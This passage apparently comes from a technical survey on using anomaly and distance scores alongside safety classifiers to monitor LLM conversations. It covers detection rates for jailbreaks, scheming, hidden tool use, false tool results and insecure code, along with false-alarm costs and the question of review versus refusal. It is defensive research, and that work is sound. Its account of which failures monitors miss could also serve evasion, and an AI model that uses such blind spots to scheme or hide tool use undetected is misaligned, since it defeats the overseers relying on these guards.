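Jailbreaks meet this condition best, because the people who write them change the wording to get past a refusal. Besides the gain on MOOD, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) provides evidence from a detector that finds a prompt's nearest neighbours among harmless reference prompts and tracks how their ranking changes from layer to layer. An outlier detector fitted only on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of rankings. On Llama 2 7B, this method caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that looked malicious, which suggests that it wasn't reacting to alarming words.

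Plain harmful requests usually don't meet the condition, as T3's low recall on HarmBench showed. Derya and Sunar (2026) accept this limit in *Revisiting JBShield*. Their outlier detector treats both harmless and plain harmful prompts as ordinary and looks only for disguised prompts.

A harm can also be missing from the training data without getting a high anomaly score. A human reader can easily tell the insecure code in MOOD from the training conversations, but the distance barely distinguished the two. An operator therefore can't assume that a harm meets this condition just because the training data lack it.

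### The classifier must miss it

A perfect novelty detector would still flag many conversations that the classifier already handles correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the usual definition of such a detector covers only whether an input comes from the training distribution and doesn't mention the monitored model. A detector is more useful to an operator with a good classifier if it identifies the inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

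In MOOD, the guard already caught 82.7% of the controlling conversations, so distance could add at most 17.3 points and added 5.1. The guard missed far more of the tool failures and insecure code, but distance also missed most of them. Distance helped most where the guard missed some of the conversations and they looked unusual, as with jailbreaks.

More labels can also help a guard catch unforeseen kinds of harmful prompts. For each of the seven unforeseen kinds, Feng and colleagues trained another guard on the original data plus the other six. The table compares these broader guards with the original guard and the distance score.

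| Kind of failure left out | Original guard with distance | Guard trained on the other six kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 47.7% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 8.5% | 40.7% |
| Controlling | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| False tool results | 2.7% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Average | 38.1% | 51.8% |

The broader guards had a higher average in all six models. Some of the seven kinds of failure resemble each other, especially the two that involve tools, so training a guard on one also helps it detect the other. In practice, operators would also have to discover and label six new kinds of failure before training a broader guard, whereas the distance needs no labels beyond those used to train the guard.

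Feng and colleagues tested whether diversity itself helps, beyond such similarities. They trained six separate guards, each on one extra kind, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. A single guard trained on all six extra kinds did much better than the separate guards on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same or worse on most others. The comparison somewhat favors the separate guards, because six guards with a 1% false positive rate each can together flag up to 6% of harmless conversations.

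Adding a distance score to a current commercial guard could help less than MOOD suggests. Developers train commercial guards on many more kinds of harm than the guards in MOOD, so commercial guards may have fewer blind spots. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) concludes more generally that supervised detectors tend to do better than unsupervised ones where labels exist, but need training data with good coverage.

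Combining two scores doesn't guarantee a gain, even when each works on its own. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis distance to a classifier's confidence score. The sum was better than either score alone for some models on pictures of textures, but it had no clear advantage on two other collections.

### The detector must learn harmless novelty quickly

The Swahili result is encouraging because adding 20 examples removed over 90% of the false alarms, but Swahili is an easy case. All 500 conversations share one obvious feature and are translations of otherwise familiar ones, and Feng and colleagues knew in advance which kind of example to add.

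Real harmless novelty may consist of many small groups. Suppose that each group needs 20 examples and behaves like Swahili afterwards, and that reviewers check every flagged conversation. The 20,000 unfamiliar conversations in the example then lead to very different numbers of false alarms:

| Groups of unfamiliar conversations | Size of each group | Approximate false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,500 |
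| 200 | 100 | 5,200 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 19,700 |

With 2,000 groups, none is large enough to supply the 20 examples, so the detector never learns that any of them is harmless. It can still improve if training on one group helps it with others, but adding Swahili conversations is unlikely to make computer logs look ordinary to it.

### A flag should lead to review instead of refusal

When a flag blocks the user, 98.4% of Swahili speakers in the example can't use the service. If a flag leads to a review instead, they may not notice anything, but the reviewers have more work. At two minutes per conversation, the 19,680 extra alarms take 656 hours to check, or almost ten hours per extra catch. After the fix, the extra alarms take about 51 hours, or 45 minutes per extra catch. Whether the extra catches justify that time depends on how serious the harm is and when the review happens, since a review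 after the reply can't undo a dangerous answer.

Reviews also produce labels that can improve the detector. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) notes that common thresholds pass 95% of familiar inputs but can also pass 60% to 96% of unfamiliar ones. Its system asks an expert about selected inputs and updates the threshold, with a mathematical guarantee that the share of unfamiliar inputs let through stays below a chosen limit. *ASAT* (2025) also uses such feedback to change the scoring formula, because no single formula works for all kinds of unfamiliar input.

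For prompts, reviewers would have to label harm instead of unfamiliarity. A score that learns from these labels becomes increasingly like a supervised classifier. The distance is then mainly useful for finding conversations to label, including kinds that the classifier would have passed without review.

Anomaly scores can also be used to screen training signals instead of user requests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* proposes flagging unusual training signals so that developers can investigate or discard them. Wrongly discarding a harmless training example usually does much less harm than wrongly refusing to answer a person. The paper's detectors distinguished unusual examples well on some of the tasks.

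### Narrow services can reject unfamiliar use

A mathematics tutoring service may want to reject recipes and tax questions, even though they are harmless. Here, Δf measures how well the detector enforces the service's purpose and is much less of a drawback. Distance scores suit this task because, as shown earlier, they separated mathematics problems from other subjects almost perfectly. The reference set is also easier to collect, because legitimate prompts cover a small range of subjects.

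However, a service can be narrow in subject but varied in language and format. The tutor's operator would want to accept a mathematics problem in Swahili, but a filter based on a distance score might reject it along with the recipes.

A trained classifier can also detect off-topic prompts. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) used language models to write many on-topic and off-topic prompts, then trained classifiers on them. This required no real user data, and the classifiers also recognised some jailbreaks and harmful prompts. The paper warns that the artificial prompts may not represent real use, particularly in several languages. A distance fitted on real traffic could therefore still catch off-topic prompts that such a classifier misses.

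Limiting an assistant to a narrow subject doesn't make harmful requests within that subject look unusual. An assistant for a pharmacy can reject everything except questions about medicines, but it still needs a classifier to pick out the dangerous ones.
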